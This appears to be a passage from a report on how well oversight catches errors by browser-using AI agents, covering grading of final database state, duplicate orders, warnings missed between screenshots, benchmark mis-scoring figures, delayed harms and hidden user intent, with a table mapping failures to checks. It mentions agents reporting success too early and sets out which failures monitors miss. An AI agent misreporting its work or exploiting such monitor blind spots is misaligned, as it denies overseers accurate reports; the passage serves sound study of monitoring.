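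Checking the website's own records is a more dependable way to tell whether a task is done. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which grades the final state of the database, including side effects, rather than the agent's closing message. This works because the testers own the database. A browser agent's user can't inspect a shop's database, so a monitor has to rely on what the shop shows, such as the order history or a confirmation email.

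A website's data can reveal errors that don't appear in the record of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent clicks "Place order", the page freezes, and the agent clicks again. The second click brings up a normal confirmation page. The record contains two clicks and one confirmation, which could mean one order or two. Checking the order history would settle the question in seconds, but only if the harness or the agent does it.

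If a price warning appears and disappears between two screenshots, neither the agent nor a monitor that uses the same images will see it. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, identifies records that omit decisive visual evidence as one source of wrong scores. An audit of 150 attempts that five tests had marked as failures found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the cases the evaluator had rejected a successful attempt, and in 4.7% the task was broken. The audit covered only attempts marked as failures, so it doesn't show how often the tests pass attempts that they should fail, which would matter more for safety.

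Missing evidence can cause false alarms as well as misses. At Browser Use, Zunic found that when software trimmed screenshots or page text to save space, the judge began to label correct answers as hallucinations because it lacked the evidence that supported them. Im found a similar fault in checks meant to stop forbidden changes. The checks used a digest that omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication, which may be why they rejected valid requests. They also did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

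Some harm happens after the record ends. An agent that signs the user up for a free trial has completed the task, and the first $15 charge arrives a month later. If it cancels an insurance policy that looked like a duplicate, the user may not discover the mistake until they make a claim. A monitor can look for warning signs such as a renewal date in the terms, but it can't observe the consequence. Checking again after a week or a month would help, but the user would have to give the agent access to the account for longer.

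The record may also not show the user's purpose. Someone delivering flowers and a stalker could both ask the agent to find out where a named person works and when the office closes, and the searches would be identical. Reviewing many tasks from one account can expose a repeated pattern, such as click fraud, but a stalker may use the agent for only one step and carry out the rest of the plan offline or through another company's product.

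The table shows which checks have the information needed to catch each failure. "Result check" means looking at the website's own records after the task. The second column assumes that the user reads the request carefully, which many people don't.

| Failure | User's approval | Check on each action | Sequence monitor | Result check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action goes beyond a vague request | Yes, if the prompt shows its effect | Often detects the danger but misjudges consent | Same weakness, but can track limits the user set earlier | Only after the action |
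| Value contradicts the request | Yes, if the prompt shows the value | Yes, if it receives the value | Yes | Yes, perhaps in time to undo it |
| Value contradicts a page read earlier | Only if the user looks at that page | Usually not | Yes, if it kept the page | Only if it also has that page |
| Only the user knows the right choice | Yes | Can sometimes detect a guess | Can detect that there were several options | No |
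| The request itself is wrong | Only if the user notices | No | No | No |
| Agent reports success too early | No, as there is no action to approve | No | Sometimes, but judges disagree | Usually |
| Second click places a duplicate order | Yes, if the agent asks again | Only if it receives earlier actions | Can detect two clicks but not two orders | Yes |
| Warning disappears between screenshots | Only if the user is watching | No | No | Only if it left a lasting effect |
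| Harm appears weeks later | Only if the prompt shows the terms | Rarely | Rarely | Only if someone checks again |
| User has a harmful purpose | No, as the user wants the action | Only if the action looks harmful by itself | Only if enough of the plan is in the record | Rarely |
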